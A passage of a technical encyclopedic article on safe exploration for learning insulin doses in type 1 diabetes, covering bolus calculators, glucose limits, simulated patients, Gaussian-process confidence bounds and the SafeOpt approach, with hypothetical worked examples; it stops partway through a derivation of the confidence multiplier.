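# Safe exploration in insulin dosing: learning doses while keeping blood glucose within limits

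## Insulin dosing as a problem of learning by trial

Safe exploration in insulin dosing is a group of methods by which an algorithm learns the right insulin dose for one person by trying doses and measuring their effects. The algorithm must keep blood glucose out of dangerous ranges during every trial. In machine learning, "exploration" means taking an action partly to find out its effect.

The patients concerned mostly have type 1 diabetes, a disease in which the immune system destroys the beta cells of the pancreas. Those cells make insulin, the hormone that causes the body's tissues to absorb glucose from the blood, and without it glucose stays high. *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development* puts the number of cases worldwide at 9.5 million in 2025. People with the disease have to take insulin by injection or through a pump. *Advanced Diabetes Management Using Artificial Intelligence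 and Continuous Glucose Monitoring Sensors* (Vettoretti, Cappon and colleagues, 2020) describes the standard therapy, which combines basal and bolus insulin. Basal insulin is a background dose that holds glucose steady when the person is not eating, such as at night. A bolus is a dose of fast-acting insulin taken before a meal to meet the rise in glucose from the food, or afterwards as a correction if glucose is still too high.

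Patients take a meal bolus several times a day, and its effect on blood glucose shows within hours, so a learning algorithm has frequent results to learn from. Many patients can follow this effect on a continuous glucose monitor (CGM), a sensor with a small electrode under the skin of the abdomen or arm. It measures glucose in the fluid between the cells every one to five minutes and sends the readings to a phone or receiver. Finger-prick tests, the older method, give only scattered readings and easily miss low glucose that causes no symptoms.

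### Glucose that is too low or too high

Glucose below 70 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL) is hypoglycaemia, and glucose above 180 mg/dL is hyperglycaemia. Readings below 54 or above 250 mg/dL are more serious. *Glycemic Goals and Hypoglycemia* (American Diabetes Association Professional Practice Committee, 2024) gives goals for the share of time that a CGM wearer spends in each of the bands set by these thresholds.

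| Glucose (mg/dL) | Name of the band | Goal for most adults |
|---|---|---|
| Above 250 | Level 2 hyperglycaemia | Under 5% of the time |
| 181–250 | Level 1 hyperglycaemia | Under 25%, counting level 2 as well |
| 70–180 | In range | Over 70% |
| 54–69 | Level 1 hypoglycaemia | Under 4%, counting level 2 as well |
| Below 54 | Level 2 hypoglycaemia | Under 1% |

High glucose does most of its damage over years, to the eyes, kidneys and nerves. The committee cites a large randomised trial in type 1 diabetes in which tighter control cut the rates of such damage by 50 to 76 per cent, which is a good reason to lower glucose. Low glucose does harm much faster. It causes shakiness, sweating and confusion, and a severe episode can lead to seizure, coma or death. Some people who have had diabetes for a long time, or who have had many lows, no longer feel the warning signs. Lows are also common. *Brain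 Regulation of Cardiac Function during Hypoglycemia* reports that people with type 1 diabetes have about two episodes a week and at least one severe episode a year.

The International Hypoglycaemia Study Group proposed three levels of hypoglycaemia. According to *Risk factors and prediction of hypoglycaemia using the Hypo-RESOLVE cohort*, the European Medicines Agency has accepted them and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has included them in draft guidance. Levels 1 and 2 are the two bands in the table. Level 3, severe hypoglycaemia, is an event in which the person is so impaired that somebody else has to help, whatever their glucose level. Engineers do not always use this definition. Krishnamoorthy and Doyle (2022), in *Personalized Dose Guidance using Safe Bayesian Optimization*, call any glucose below 54 "severe", so when they report no severe hypoglycaemia in a simulation, they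 mean that glucose never fell below 54. Level 3 events cannot occur in a simulation because a simulated patient cannot need anyone's help.

### The bolus calculator

Patients work out a bolus by hand or with an app, the bolus calculator. The formula that Vettoretti and colleagues give for it has three terms:

$$B = \frac{\text{CHO}}{\text{CR}} + \frac{G_c - G_T}{\text{CF}} - \text{IOB}$$

CHO is the carbohydrate in the meal, in grams, and CR is the carbohydrate ratio, the number of grams that one unit of insulin covers. The middle term corrects for the difference between current glucose, $G_c$, and the target, $G_T$. CF is the correction factor, the fall in glucose that one unit produces. IOB, or insulin on board, is insulin from earlier boluses that is still active, and leaving it out would mean dosing twice for the same glucose.

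A hypothetical patient with a blood glucose of 145 mg/dL is about to eat 40 g of carbohydrate. The target is 112.5 mg/dL, the carbohydrate ratio is 10 g per unit of insulin, the correction factor is 40 mg/dL per unit, and no insulin from earlier doses is still active. The meal requires 40/10 = 4 units and the correction requires (145 − 112.5)/40 ≈ 0.81 units, so the bolus is 4.81 units.

The same arithmetic gives a predicted glucose for any other dose. Without insulin the meal would raise glucose by 4 × 40 = 160 mg/dL, to 305, and each unit takes 40 off:

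$$\text{glucose} = 305 - 40 \times \text{dose}$$

On this line, doses between about 3.1 and 5.9 units leave the patient's glucose between 70 and 180. The recommended dose leaves it closer to the lower limit than to the upper one, and a little over one extra unit is enough to cause hypoglycaemia.

The dose calculation depends on the ratio and the factor being right. Suppose the patient's true ratio is 15 g per unit and everything else is as before. The meal then needs only 2.67 units, so the patient has taken 1.33 too many, and glucose ends at about 59. With the factor held at 40, the calculated dose keeps this patient in range only if the true ratio is between roughly 7.1 and 13.6. Ratios vary more widely than that between people. Cobelli (2022), in slides on a widely used population of simulated patients, lists carbohydrate ratios for 100 adults that average 10.5 and range from 4.6 to 21.1.

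### Why the settings are uncertain

No blood test measures a person's carbohydrate ratio. Clinicians start from rules of thumb that use factors such as age and body weight, then adjust the settings at visits after reviewing the patient's glucose records. *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator* (Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues, 2014) uses one such rule to set the correction factor for its simulated patients, dividing 1700 by the number of units of insulin the person takes in a day. The invented patient's factor of 40 would correspond to 42.5 units a day. This is a population rule, and the right factor for an individual can differ substantially from the one it gives.

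To find the ratio, Dalla Man and colleagues repeatedly gave each simulated patient a 50 g meal from the same resting state, which no clinic can do exactly with a living patient. They looked for the bolus that met three conditions: glucose after three hours between 85 and 110 per cent of its starting level, a minimum above 90 mg/dL, and a peak 40 to 80 mg/dL above the start. The ratio is 50 g divided by that bolus.

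The quantities also change over time. Insulin sensitivity, the strength of the body's response to a given amount of insulin, varies with the time of day and, according to Vettoretti and colleagues, with physical activity, illness, stress and hormonal cycles. In *Circadian Variability of Insulin Sensitivity* (2015), Visentin, Dalla Man and colleagues cite an earlier study of theirs that measured lower sensitivity at breakfast than at lunch or dinner, though the group was too small for the difference to reach statistical significance. Many patients therefore use different settings at different hours, and all of those settings need revising from time to time. Krishnamoorthy and Doyle call the parameters "typically unknown" and treat high uncertainty as normal. That may be a bit strong for a patient whose clinic has tuned the calculator over several years, but it fits someone newly diagnosed.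 Wrong carbohydrate counts and sensor error add to the uncertainty.

### Observe, dose, measure, choose again

Since every bolus produces a glucose reading, the doses themselves can supply the missing information. Demirel, Celik and Tekin (2021), in *ESCADA*, write this down as a learning problem that runs in rounds. In round $n$ the algorithm observes a context $z_n$, which in their experiments is the carbohydrate in the meal and the glucose before it. It recommends a dose $d_n$ between zero and some maximum. Later it receives a glucose reading,

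$$y_n = f(z_n, d_n) + \nu_n$$

where $f$ is the patient's true response to each pair of context and dose, and $\nu_n$ is random measurement noise. Nobody knows $f$. The algorithm adds the new reading to its record and goes on to the next meal. In their simulations the reading comes 150 minutes after eating and the target is 112.5 mg/dL. They score a run by its regret, the sum over all rounds of the distance between $f(z_n, d_n)$ and the target.

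Computer scientists call this kind of task a contextual bandit, after the slot machine. A gambler learns which machine pays best only by playing them. Learning insulin doses this way is slow because each meal allows only one dose, and no one can go back to see how a different dose would have worked. Krishnamoorthy and Doyle simulate three weeks with three meals a day, or 63 trials per patient.

Any learner in this position has to divide its trials between exploitation, which means giving the dose that looks best on present evidence, and exploration, which means giving a dose whose effect is less certain because the result may improve later doses. If 4.81 units leave the invented patient at 135 mg/dL, a learner that only exploits might keep giving that dose indefinitely, although 5.3 units would have come closer to the target. Well-known bandit algorithms use optimism to encourage exploration.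 They favor options whose results might be very good, and these are often the options whose results are most uncertain.

This is dangerous in a device that recommends insulin, because the doses with the least data are those far from anything the patient has taken, including large ones. On the invented patient's line, 7 units would bring glucose to 25 mg/dL. Demirel and colleagues ran a standard optimistic algorithm, GP-UCB, on simulated patients without a safety rule. Between 6 and 29 per cent of its doses led to hypoglycaemia, depending on how they scored the outcome. Some of those errors would have given the algorithm a lot of useful information, but a patient cannot be asked to undergo hypoglycaemia to provide it. Giving no insulin is also unsafe, since it leaves the invented patient at 305 mg/dL after every such meal.

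The learner has to predict the outcomes of doses that this patient has never taken, with a margin of error for each prediction. It can then restrict its trials to a *safe set*, the doses whose outcomes it currently treats as certain enough to stay within the limits.

### Predictions with a margin: the Gaussian process

The usual statistical model for this is the Gaussian process, which gives a predicted outcome and a standard deviation for every possible dose, including untried ones. It is based on the assumption that similar doses in similar contexts have similar effects. After a reading at 4.8 units, its predictions are fairly certain for 4.9 units, less certain for 4 and hardly more certain than before for 2.

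The *kernel*, a function $k(x, x')$, sets how similar two cases are. Here $x$ stands for a context and a dose taken together, so a 45 g meal can inform the dose for a 40 g meal. After $N$ readings $y_N$ at the points $x_1, \dots, x_N$, the prediction and its variance at any point $x$ are

$$\mu_N(x) = k_N(x)^T (K_N + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} y_N$$

$$\sigma_N^2(x) = k(x,x) - k_N(x)^T (K_N + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} k_N(x)$$

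The vector $k_N(x)$ lists the similarity of $x$ to each past case, and the matrix $K_N$ lists the similarities of the past cases to one another. The noise variance of a reading is $\sigma^2$, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The prediction is a weighted sum of past readings in which similar cases count for more. Before any data, the variance is $k(x,x)$. Past cases reduce it, and closer cases reduce it more.

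A single reading is enough to show the mechanism. Let the starting guess for the invented patient be the calculator's line, and apply the formulas to the differences between the readings and that line. Assume that the line may be off by a standard deviation of 40 mg/dL and that a reading has a noise of 10. Let similarity fall off with distance in dose as $k(d, d') = 40^2 \exp(-(d-d')^2/2)$. The patient takes 4.81 units and ends at 92.5 mg/dL, 20 lower than expected. At that same dose the model accepts 1600/(1600 + 100), or 94 per cent, of the surprise. Elsewhere it accepts less:

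| Dose (units) | Predicted glucose before | Predicted glucose after | Standard deviation after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.81 | 232.5 | 232 | 40 |
| 3.81 | 152.5 | 141 | 32 |
| 4.81 | 112.5 | 94 | 10 |
| 5.81 | 72.5 | 61 | 32 |

One reading has moved the prediction for 5.81 units from just inside the range to clearly below it, but has given the model almost no information about 1.81 units.

The formula for the prediction includes the readings $y_N$, but the formula for the variance does not. If the patient had ended at 30 mg/dL, the predictions would have dropped much further, but the standard deviations in the last column would be exactly the same. The margin depends on where the trials were and on the kernel and noise level chosen beforehand. Even if those choices are poor, a surprising result does not by itself widen the margin.

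### Simulated patients

Demirel and colleagues call online experimentation in the clinic hazardous, and researchers in this field generally turn to simulated patients first. They call such tests *in silico*. The usual tool is the UVA/Padova simulator, from the University of Virginia and the University of Padova. It is a set of differential equations that follow carbohydrate through the stomach and gut into the blood, and insulin from under the skin into the blood and liver. Dalla Man and colleagues give this equation for the part of glucose uptake that depends on insulin:

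$$U_{id} = \frac{(V_{m0} + V_{mx} X)\, G_t}{K_{m0} + G_t}$$

$G_t$ is the glucose in the tissues and $X$ is the action of insulin there, which lags behind the insulin level in the blood. The other symbols are constants that differ from patient to patient. Uptake levels off as glucose rises, so the calculator's assumption that each unit of insulin lowers glucose by a fixed 40 mg/dL is an approximation even for a simulated patient.

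A virtual patient is one complete set of values for the constants. The full population has 100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children, which the developers drew at random from a statistical distribution. *Efficient Closed Loop Simulation of Do-It-Yourself Artificial Pancreas Systems* describes a version with ten of each. Demirel and colleagues also use 30 patients, through an open-source copy.

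In 2008 the FDA accepted the simulator as a substitute for animal trials in the preclinical testing of certain insulin treatments, including closed-loop control, in which an algorithm uses sensor readings to adjust a pump. Papers often call the simulator "FDA approved", but the agency accepted it only for this use, and that acceptance does not certify dosing algorithms that do well on it. The review *Diabetes Technology* warns that good performance in simulation does not guarantee good performance in patients. It describes simulation as useful for testing extreme situations and ruling out approaches that do not work.

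For safety research, the most awkward gap in the 2008 version was that it produced too little hypoglycaemia. Visentin, Dalla Man and colleagues (2014) note in *The University of Virginia/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator Matches the Glucose Traces* that lows were much more frequent in closed-loop trials with patients than in the simulator. The 2013 version made insulin act more strongly once glucose is low, and added glucagon, the hormone that causes the liver to release glucose. A low count of hypoglycaemic events is therefore weaker evidence of safety when it comes from the older version. Demirel and colleagues cite the 2009 description of the original simulator, while Krishnamoorthy and Doyle cite the 2013 version.

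The 2008 and 2013 versions also do not model time of day. According to *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes*, the same meal gives the same glucose curve at breakfast and at dinner. The drift that makes real settings outdated is therefore missing unless an experimenter adds it. In *The UVA/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator Goes From Single Meal*, Visentin, Schiavon and colleagues (2018) built a later version that reproduces the variation within a day. According to *A metamodel-based flexible insulin therapy for type 1 diabetes patients*, the simulator also does not model the effect of physical activity on glucose, and groups that want to study it have had to use other virtual populations.

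## What it means to keep glucose within hard bounds

Besides the limits of 70 and 180 mg/dL, a definition of a safe dose must specify how often a dose may put glucose outside them, which glucose value they apply to, and whether the upper limit is as strict as the lower one. Research groups have made these choices differently, so they can mean quite different things when they call an algorithm safe.

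### Five kinds of constraint

A *hard bound* is a limit that must hold for every dose. Demirel and colleagues require this, with $f(z_n, d_n)$ staying between the two limits in every round. With Gaussian noise, no algorithm can guarantee this with certainty if it tries doses beyond those assumed safe at the start, because an unlucky series of readings can always make an unsafe dose look safe. Researchers instead prove guarantees with a failure probability δ, and some only limit average harm or penalize violations.

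| Constraint | Formal statement | What it permits over a year, with δ = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Every dose safe | $70 \le f(z_n,d_n) \le 180$ for all $n$ | No violations |
| Every dose safe with probability 1−δ over the whole run | $P(70 \le f(z_n,d_n) \le 180 \text{ for all } n) \ge 1-\delta$ | Any violation at all in about 1% of patients |
| Each dose safe with probability 1−δ, taken singly | $P(70 \le f(z_n,d_n) \le 180) \ge 1-\delta$ for each $n$ | About 11 violations per patient |
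| Average harm below a limit | $E[\text{harm}] \le \text{limit}$ | Severe episodes, if enough good days offset them |
| Harm penalised in the objective | minimise cost + weight × harm | Any harm that buys a large enough gain |

Three meals a day means 1,095 doses a year, and a 1 per cent chance of failure on each gives the 11 expected violations. If the failures are independent, the chance of a year without any is $0.99^{1095}$, roughly 1 in 60,000. Even a three-week trial of 63 meals has only a 53 per cent chance of no violations.

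The whole-run guarantee is far stronger. Its 1 per cent failure probability, δ, is taken over the random data, while the function $f$ is fixed, as Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) explain in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*. So δ is the share of runs that would fail if the same patient repeated the year many times with fresh measurement noise. It carries over to a share of patients only if the theorem's assumptions hold for each of them. The guarantee also doesn't limit the number of violations in a run that fails.

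Dividing δ by the number of doses is a simple way to turn the per-dose guarantee into one for the whole run. If errors are normally distributed, this widens the one-sided margin from 2.3 to 4.3 standard deviations. With a standard deviation of 10 mg/dL, the margin grows from 23 to 43 mg/dL, which lowers the highest allowed dose for the hypothetical patient in the previous section by half a unit.

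Dividing δ is still not enough, because the algorithm uses the predictions to choose its doses. Fiedler and colleagues point out that the standard deviation of a Gaussian process measures uncertainty at one point, whereas a safe algorithm needs bounds that hold at all points and in all rounds at once. An algorithm that searches hundreds of doses for one that looks safe has hundreds of chances to find one whose risk the model underestimates.

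Krishnamoorthy and Doyle (2022), in *Safe Bayesian Optimization using Interior-Point Methods*, state their safety theorem for each dose separately, but the lemma behind it covers all doses and all rounds together. Because their insulin application has only one safety constraint, the same proof supports the stronger, whole-run guarantee there. Demirel and colleagues state the whole-run guarantee directly in their theorem.

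Limits on averages are common in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards over many attempts, and early drug trials use them for toxicity. In *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Control of Type 1 Diabetes*, Baldisseri, Lops and colleagues (2026) trained one insulin controller with a tolerance of 5 per cent for glucose below 90 mg/dL and 20 per cent for glucose above 140. These tolerances apply to averages that give later times less weight. Ignoring that weighting, spending 72 minutes (5 per cent of the day) below 90 on each of twenty days gives the same average as spending one whole day below 90 and no time below it on the other nineteen.

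During training, a multiplier on each cost rises whenever the measured cost exceeds its limit:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta(\bar{C} - d)\big)$$

Here $\bar{C}$ is the average cost in the last training episode, $d$ is the limit and $\eta$ is a step size. The limit therefore acts as a penalty that grows until the controller changes its behaviour. The penalty did not grow large enough in this case. The simulated patient whose results the paper tabulates spent 45 per cent of the time above 140, more than twice the tolerance, although glucose never fell below 70.

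A fixed penalty is weaker still, and the regret that Demirel and colleagues use shows how it can fail. With a target of 112.5, the regret is 47.5 for a glucose of 65 and 52.5 for a glucose of 165. An algorithm that minimised this regret without glucose limits would therefore choose 65, which is hypoglycaemic, over 165.

The second controller of Baldisseri and colleagues uses a step-by-step condition called a control barrier. They define $h = G - 90$, where $G$ is glucose, and require each new value of $h$ to be at least $(1-\eta)$ times the previous one. With $\eta = 0.1$ and a glucose of 120, the next value must be at least 117. If this condition always holds, glucose that starts above 90 can approach 90 but never cross it. In training, however, they replace the condition with a penalty on the violations that a linear patient model predicts, averaged over batches of past data, which makes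 the constraint softer than its formula suggests.

### Which glucose value has to stay within the limits

On the invented patient's line, each dose has a single glucose value. Real glucose after a meal follows a curve over several hours, and a constraint has to pick something from it. Demirel and colleagues take the value 150 minutes after the meal. Krishnamoorthy and Doyle take the lowest CGM reading between the post-meal peak, at time $t_p$, and six hours after the meal. For a dose $x$ and readings $y(t)$, their constraint is

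$$f^1(x) = \min_{t_p \le t \le 6\,\text{h}} y(t) - 70 \ \ge\ 0$$

The choice matters because injected insulin acts slowly and can outlast the meal. A hypothetical patient could have this trace:

| Minutes after the meal | 0 | 75 | 150 | 240 | 300 | 360 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose (mg/dL) | 115 | 205 | 118 | 76 | 61 | 72 |

At 150 minutes glucose is 118, close to the target, so the dose passes the first test easily. The lowest value after the peak is 61, so $f^1 = -9$ and the dose fails the second. An algorithm given only the 150-minute value would record this as one of its best doses and give it again. Neither constraint depends on the peak, which is 205.

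Late lows of this sort also happen in real patients. *Suspension of basal insulin to avoid hypoglycemia in type 1 diabetes* describes two pump users whose breakfast boluses reached peak action too late. They had poor glucose control after the meal and hypoglycaemia later.

The lowest reading is the better safety measure, but the algorithm has to wait six hours for it. Many people eat lunch less than six hours after breakfast, so the lunchtime dose may have contributed to the lowest reading. A reading at 150 minutes is easier to attribute to one bolus.

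### True glucose and measured glucose

The limits of Demirel and colleagues apply to $f$, the underlying response, not to the reading $y$. No algorithm could guarantee them for $y$, because Gaussian noise can push a reading past any limit. Suppose the lower limit is 70 and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. If $f$ is 75, the dose is safe by definition, yet 31 per cent of readings will fall below 70. If $f$ is 65, the dose is unsafe, but 31 per cent of readings will still be above 70. Counting low readings therefore does not give the number of violations.

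Taking the minimum of a whole trace makes the effect of sensor error worse. If glucose sits at 80 mg/dL for an hour and a sensor takes twelve readings with independent errors of 8 mg/dL, the lowest reading will average about 67. Errors in real sensors are correlated from one reading to the next, which weakens the effect but does not remove it. Krishnamoorthy and Doyle saw this effect in their simulations, where sensor noise accounted for every reading below 70. They could tell because a simulator also gives the true glucose, which is harder to check in a clinic.

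A deeper problem is that the model treats all random variation around $f$ as measurement error. In a patient, the same dose with the same meal gives different readings on different days, partly because glucose itself differs. If $f$ is 75 and this real variation has a standard deviation of 10, the patient becomes hypoglycaemic after about three in ten such meals, even though $f$ satisfies the constraint every time.

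### One limit or two

Demirel and colleagues set both a lower and an upper limit on glucose. They note that the earlier safe-exploration methods they compare with all had a one-sided limit. Krishnamoorthy and Doyle also use only a lower limit. They account for high glucose in the cost function, which sums a penalty on the glucose readings over the six hours.

Townsend, Seron and Goodwin (2017) prove in *Characterisation of Optimal Responses to Pulse Inputs in the Bergman Minimal Model* that more insulin means lower glucose at every later moment in a standard small model of glucose and insulin. With only a lower limit on glucose, the safe doses therefore run from zero up to a maximum. For the invented patient, that range is 0 to 5.9 units, compared with 3.1 to 5.9 units when glucose also has an upper limit.

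Whether glucose has one limit or two makes a large difference at the start of learning. With only a lower limit, a very small dose is nearly always safe, and Krishnamoorthy and Doyle start every virtual patient at 0.5 units. With two limits, learning has to start from a dose already known to put the patient in range.

The one-sided limit allows very poor control. Half a unit would leave the invented patient at 285 mg/dL, which is level 2 hyperglycaemia. A learner could repeat that dose indefinitely without breaking any constraint, and only the cost function would lead it to change the dose.

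The main argument for treating the limits differently is that low glucose does harm much faster than high glucose. A dose that is too large is also harder to correct than one that is too small, because a patient can take more insulin but cannot remove what has already been delivered. Dodek and Miklovičová (2022), in *Maximizing performance of linear model predictive control of glycemia for T1DM subjects*, stress that a device that delivers only insulin cannot actively raise glucose. Carrasco, Fu and colleagues (2014), in *Performance Limitations Arising in Closed Loop Control of Blood Glucose*, used a symmetrical cost function in their controller and suggested that future work use different costs for low and high glucose.

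Setting no upper limit on glucose seems reasonable for a single meal, since a reading of 200 mg/dL is far less dangerous than one of 40. It is less convincing over weeks of learning, when the algorithm might leave glucose high after every meal.

### Meals for which no dose satisfies both limits

Two limits can also conflict. Krishnamoorthy and Doyle cite Goodwin, Medioli and colleagues (2015), *A fundamental control limitation for linear positive systems*, for the "unavoidable undershoot" that follows too much insulin. The 2017 paper by Townsend, Seron and Goodwin extends that limitation to a non-linear model, for a single bolus. In this model, glucose $g$ changes according to

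$$\frac{dg}{dt} = -g(t)\,h(t) + w(t)$$

where $w$ is the rate at which glucose enters the blood from the meal and the liver, and $h$ is the strength of its removal, which rises with insulin. At a peak or a trough the rate of change is zero, so glucose there equals $w/h$. The lower limit restricts $h$ at the trough, and thereby the size of the bolus. The same bolus has to provide the insulin action at the peak. A limit on the bolus therefore sets a minimum height for the peak, and Townsend and colleagues call that peak unavoidable.

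Suppose, for illustration, that glucose enters the blood at 6 mg/dL per minute at the peak, during digestion, and at 2 mg/dL per minute at the trough, when only the liver supplies it. If $h$ is the same at both moments, peak glucose is three times trough glucose. A bolus that takes the trough to exactly 70 mg/dL therefore leaves a peak of 210 mg/dL. More insulin causes hypoglycaemia and less raises the peak further, so no dose given at that time keeps the whole curve between 70 and 180 mg/dL.

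Injecting earlier can help because more of the insulin then acts during the glucose peak, but glucose may fall too far before the food raises it. In *Optimal Responses to Constrained Bolus Inputs to Models of T1D*, Townsend, Seron and Magdelaine (2022) work out the best timing and duration of the bolus for a second model and find the same limit, beyond which lowering the peak causes hypoglycaemia. They also prove that, if either the timing or the duration is fixed, lowering the minimum permitted glucose level allows a lower peak.

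Uncertainty makes the conflict worse. The best possible bolus takes glucose right down to the limit, so a small error in the model can take it below. Townsend, Seron and colleagues (2018), in *Control Limitations in Models of T1DM and the Robustness of Optimal Insulin*, tested such inputs in simulation and found them generally not robust to errors in the model and its parameters. A cautious learner would aim for a trough of, say, 80 mg/dL, but in the example above that 10 mg/dL margin raises the peak from 210 to 240.

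A controller designed to be safe for many different patients may do little for a typical one. Carrasco and colleagues designed a single controller that had to remain stable and keep glucose above 50 mg/dL after a 60 g meal, for every combination of patient parameters in a wide range. On the typical patient, its mean squared error was 164.4, compared with 169.8 for a constant insulin supply with no controller. They expect that fitting the model to each person would improve the result, which is also the hope behind learning doses individually.

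An algorithm needs a rule for when the limits conflict. Dodek and Miklovičová built one into a pump controller that repeatedly plans insulin delivery over the next few hours. Before each plan, the controller solves a small optimisation problem based on the Farkas lemma, a theorem that a set of linear inequalities has no solution exactly when some weighted sum of them is a contradiction, such as zero being less than a negative number. If the controller finds a contradiction, it raises an alarm and loosens the limits step by step. With the settings they suggest for diabetes, each step raises the upper limit by 10 per cent and lowers the lower limit by 1 per cent.

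One simulation study deliberately set limits that could not be satisfied, 5.0 and 6.5 mmol/l (about 90 and 117 mg/dL). Glucose ranged from 4.9 to 8.3 mmol/l, exceeding the upper limit by as much as 1.8 mmol/l but falling at most 0.1 mmol/l below the lower one. Those limits were unrealistically tight, but the study's usual range of 4.5 to 9 mmol/l also became impossible to satisfy when the simulated patient announced meals inaccurately.

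Demirel and colleagues exclude such conflicts by assuming that, in every context, some dose brings $f$ exactly to the target. This assumption is mild for glucose at 150 minutes, which falls steadily as the dose increases and so must pass through the target if it starts above it. The assumption holds even for the patient in whom every dose causes either a peak of 210 or a trough below 70, so a constraint on glucose at a single moment can be met while that conflict remains.

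The assumption can also fail at 150 minutes. If the invented patient has a glucose of 75 and eats a 5 g snack, glucose reaches only 95 without insulin, and no dose can raise it to 112.5. If glucose is 60 and the patient eats nothing, every dose leaves glucose below the lower limit. The patient needs sugar, which the algorithm can't give. The simulated meals of Demirel and colleagues had 20 to 80 g of carbohydrate and started from 100 to 150 mg/dL, so they included neither case. Krishnamoorthy and Doyle need a weaker assumption, that some known starting dose keeps glucose above 70. Even that can fail, for instance when the basal dose is so high that glucose would fall below 70 without a bolus.

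## Building a safe set of doses from confidence bounds

A safe-exploration algorithm puts a confidence interval around the glucose value it predicts for each dose, and allows the dose only if the whole interval lies within the limits. The review *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) calls this use of confidence bounds the most popular way to find a safe set. The method goes back to the SafeOpt algorithm, which Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) presented in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*.

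### From readings to intervals

At the start of each round, the algorithm applies the Gaussian process formulas to all the readings so far to compute a prediction $\mu(d)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(d)$ for every dose $d$ on a grid. The designers fix the kernel and the noise level beforehand. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, tune the flight controllers of small drones and deliberately keep the kernel fixed as data come in. Re-estimating the kernel from data the algorithm itself selected can produce intervals that miss the true function.

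The algorithm then computes a lower and an upper confidence bound for each dose,

$$\ell_n(d) = \mu_{n-1}(d) - \beta_n\,\sigma_{n-1}(d), \qquad u_n(d) = \mu_{n-1}(d) + \beta_n\,\sigma_{n-1}(d)$$

and keeps the doses that pass both limits:

$$S_n = \{\, d : \ell_n(d) \ge 70 \ \text{ and } \ u_n(d) \le 180 \,\}$$

The confidence multiplier $\beta_n$ is the number of standard deviations the confidence interval extends on each side of the prediction. Sui et al. and Berkenkamp et al. write this multiplier as $\sqrt{\beta_n}$, so their β of 4 is a β of 2 here.

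Suppose the invented patient eats the usual 40 g meal four times, each time starting at a glucose of 145 mg/dL and taking 4 units. The resulting readings average 145 mg/dL, as the calculator's line predicts. As in the earlier example, the standard deviation is 40 mg/dL before any data and the noise is 10 mg/dL. The four readings reduce the standard deviation at 4 units to $40/\sqrt{65}$, or about 5 mg/dL. With β = 2, the interval runs from 135 to 155 mg/dL, so 4 units is in the safe set.

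At 5 units the model predicts 105 mg/dL, which is closer to the target. But the patient has never taken 5 units, and the standard deviation there is still 32. The interval runs from 41 to 169, so the algorithm leaves 5 units out of the safe set. Many doses outside a safe set are harmless but have too little data to be included.

The original SafeOpt has a single lower threshold. Berkenkamp and colleagues extended it to any number of constraints of the form $g_i \ge 0$. A glucose range can be written as two such constraints, $f - 70 \ge 0$ and $180 - f \ge 0$. Both use the same function $f$, so one Gaussian process is enough.

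### Why the bounds have to hold everywhere at once

The safety proof needs one statement about all the intervals together:

$$P\big(\ell_n(d) \le f(d) \le u_n(d) \ \text{ for all doses } d \text{ and all rounds } n\big) \ge 1-\delta$$

The confidence intervals must hold for all doses at once, because an algorithm that searches many doses tends to pick those whose risk the model underestimates.

A valid confidence bound must also allow for each round's dose depending on earlier results. Textbook confidence intervals assume that the doses were fixed before any results came in, but here the noise in Monday's glucose reading influences Tuesday's dose.

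In each round, SafeOpt also keeps only the overlap between the new interval and the previous one, so the bounds can tighten but never loosen, and a dose that has entered the safe set stays there. This is harmless as long as every interval contains the true value, but an error is permanent. If the fifth round gives a lower bound of 80 for a dose that really leaves the patient at 65, no later reading can lower that bound. The practical version by Berkenkamp and colleagues recomputes the interval in every round, so a run of low readings can remove a dose from the safe set.

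Some methods give a weaker guarantee that covers each round separately. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) proves safety per iteration. Berkenkamp and colleagues note that keeping β constant roughly bounds the chance of failure per round, not over the whole run.

Converting a per-step safety guarantee into one for the whole run can limit exploration. In *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, Sui, Zhuang and colleagues (2018) compared their own method with one that guarantees safety only at each step. To match a 10 per cent failure probability over 100 rounds, they allowed the per-step method a failure probability of 0.1 per cent in each round. It then explored so cautiously that it failed to find the best point.

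### The multiplier

Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, proved that the intervals hold for all doses and all rounds at once if

$$\beta_n = B + R\sqrt{2\big(\gamma_{n-1} + 1 + \ln(1/\delta)\big)}$$

| Symbol | Meaning | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| $B$ | Upper limit on the RKHS norm of $f$, a measure of how large and how uneven $f$ is relative to the kernel | The designer, as an assumption |
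| $R$ | Size of the noise, whose tails must be no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation $R$ | The designer, from knowledge of the sensor and the patient |
| $\gamma_{n-1}$ | The most information that $n-1$ readings could give about $f$, whatever the doses | A computer, from the kernel, the noise level and the possible doses and contexts |
| $\delta$ | The failure probability for the whole run | Whoever decides how much risk is acceptable |

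The two terms cover two sources of error. A Gaussian process pulls its predictions towards the starting guess, so they would have some error even if the readings had no noise. Chowdhury and Gopalan show that this error is at most $B\,\sigma(d)$ at any dose.

The square root accounts for the error from noise. The proof builds a running score from the accumulated noise, and its expected value never exceeds 1. The chance that the score ever passes $1/\delta$ is therefore at most $\delta$, however the algorithm uses past readings to pick the next dose. Because the score measures the accumulated noise as a whole, a single bound on it applies to every dose. Chowdhury and Gopalan contrast this with an earlier result by Maillard, which held only for one dose fixed in advance.

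The formula is easier to judge with numbers in it. Measure glucose in multiples of the noise, 10 mg/dL, so that $R = 1$. (The theorem also sets the noise variance in the model slightly above 1 in these units, at 1.03 for a run of 63 meals.) Let $B = 2$. With a starting standard deviation of 40, this means that the patient's true response never departs from the calculator's line by more than 2 × 40 = 80 mg/dL. After one reading $\gamma$ is $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1 + 1600/100)$, or 1.42. With a failure probability of 1 per cent,

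$$\beta = 2 + \sqrt{2(1.42 + 1 + 4.61)} \approx 5.7$$

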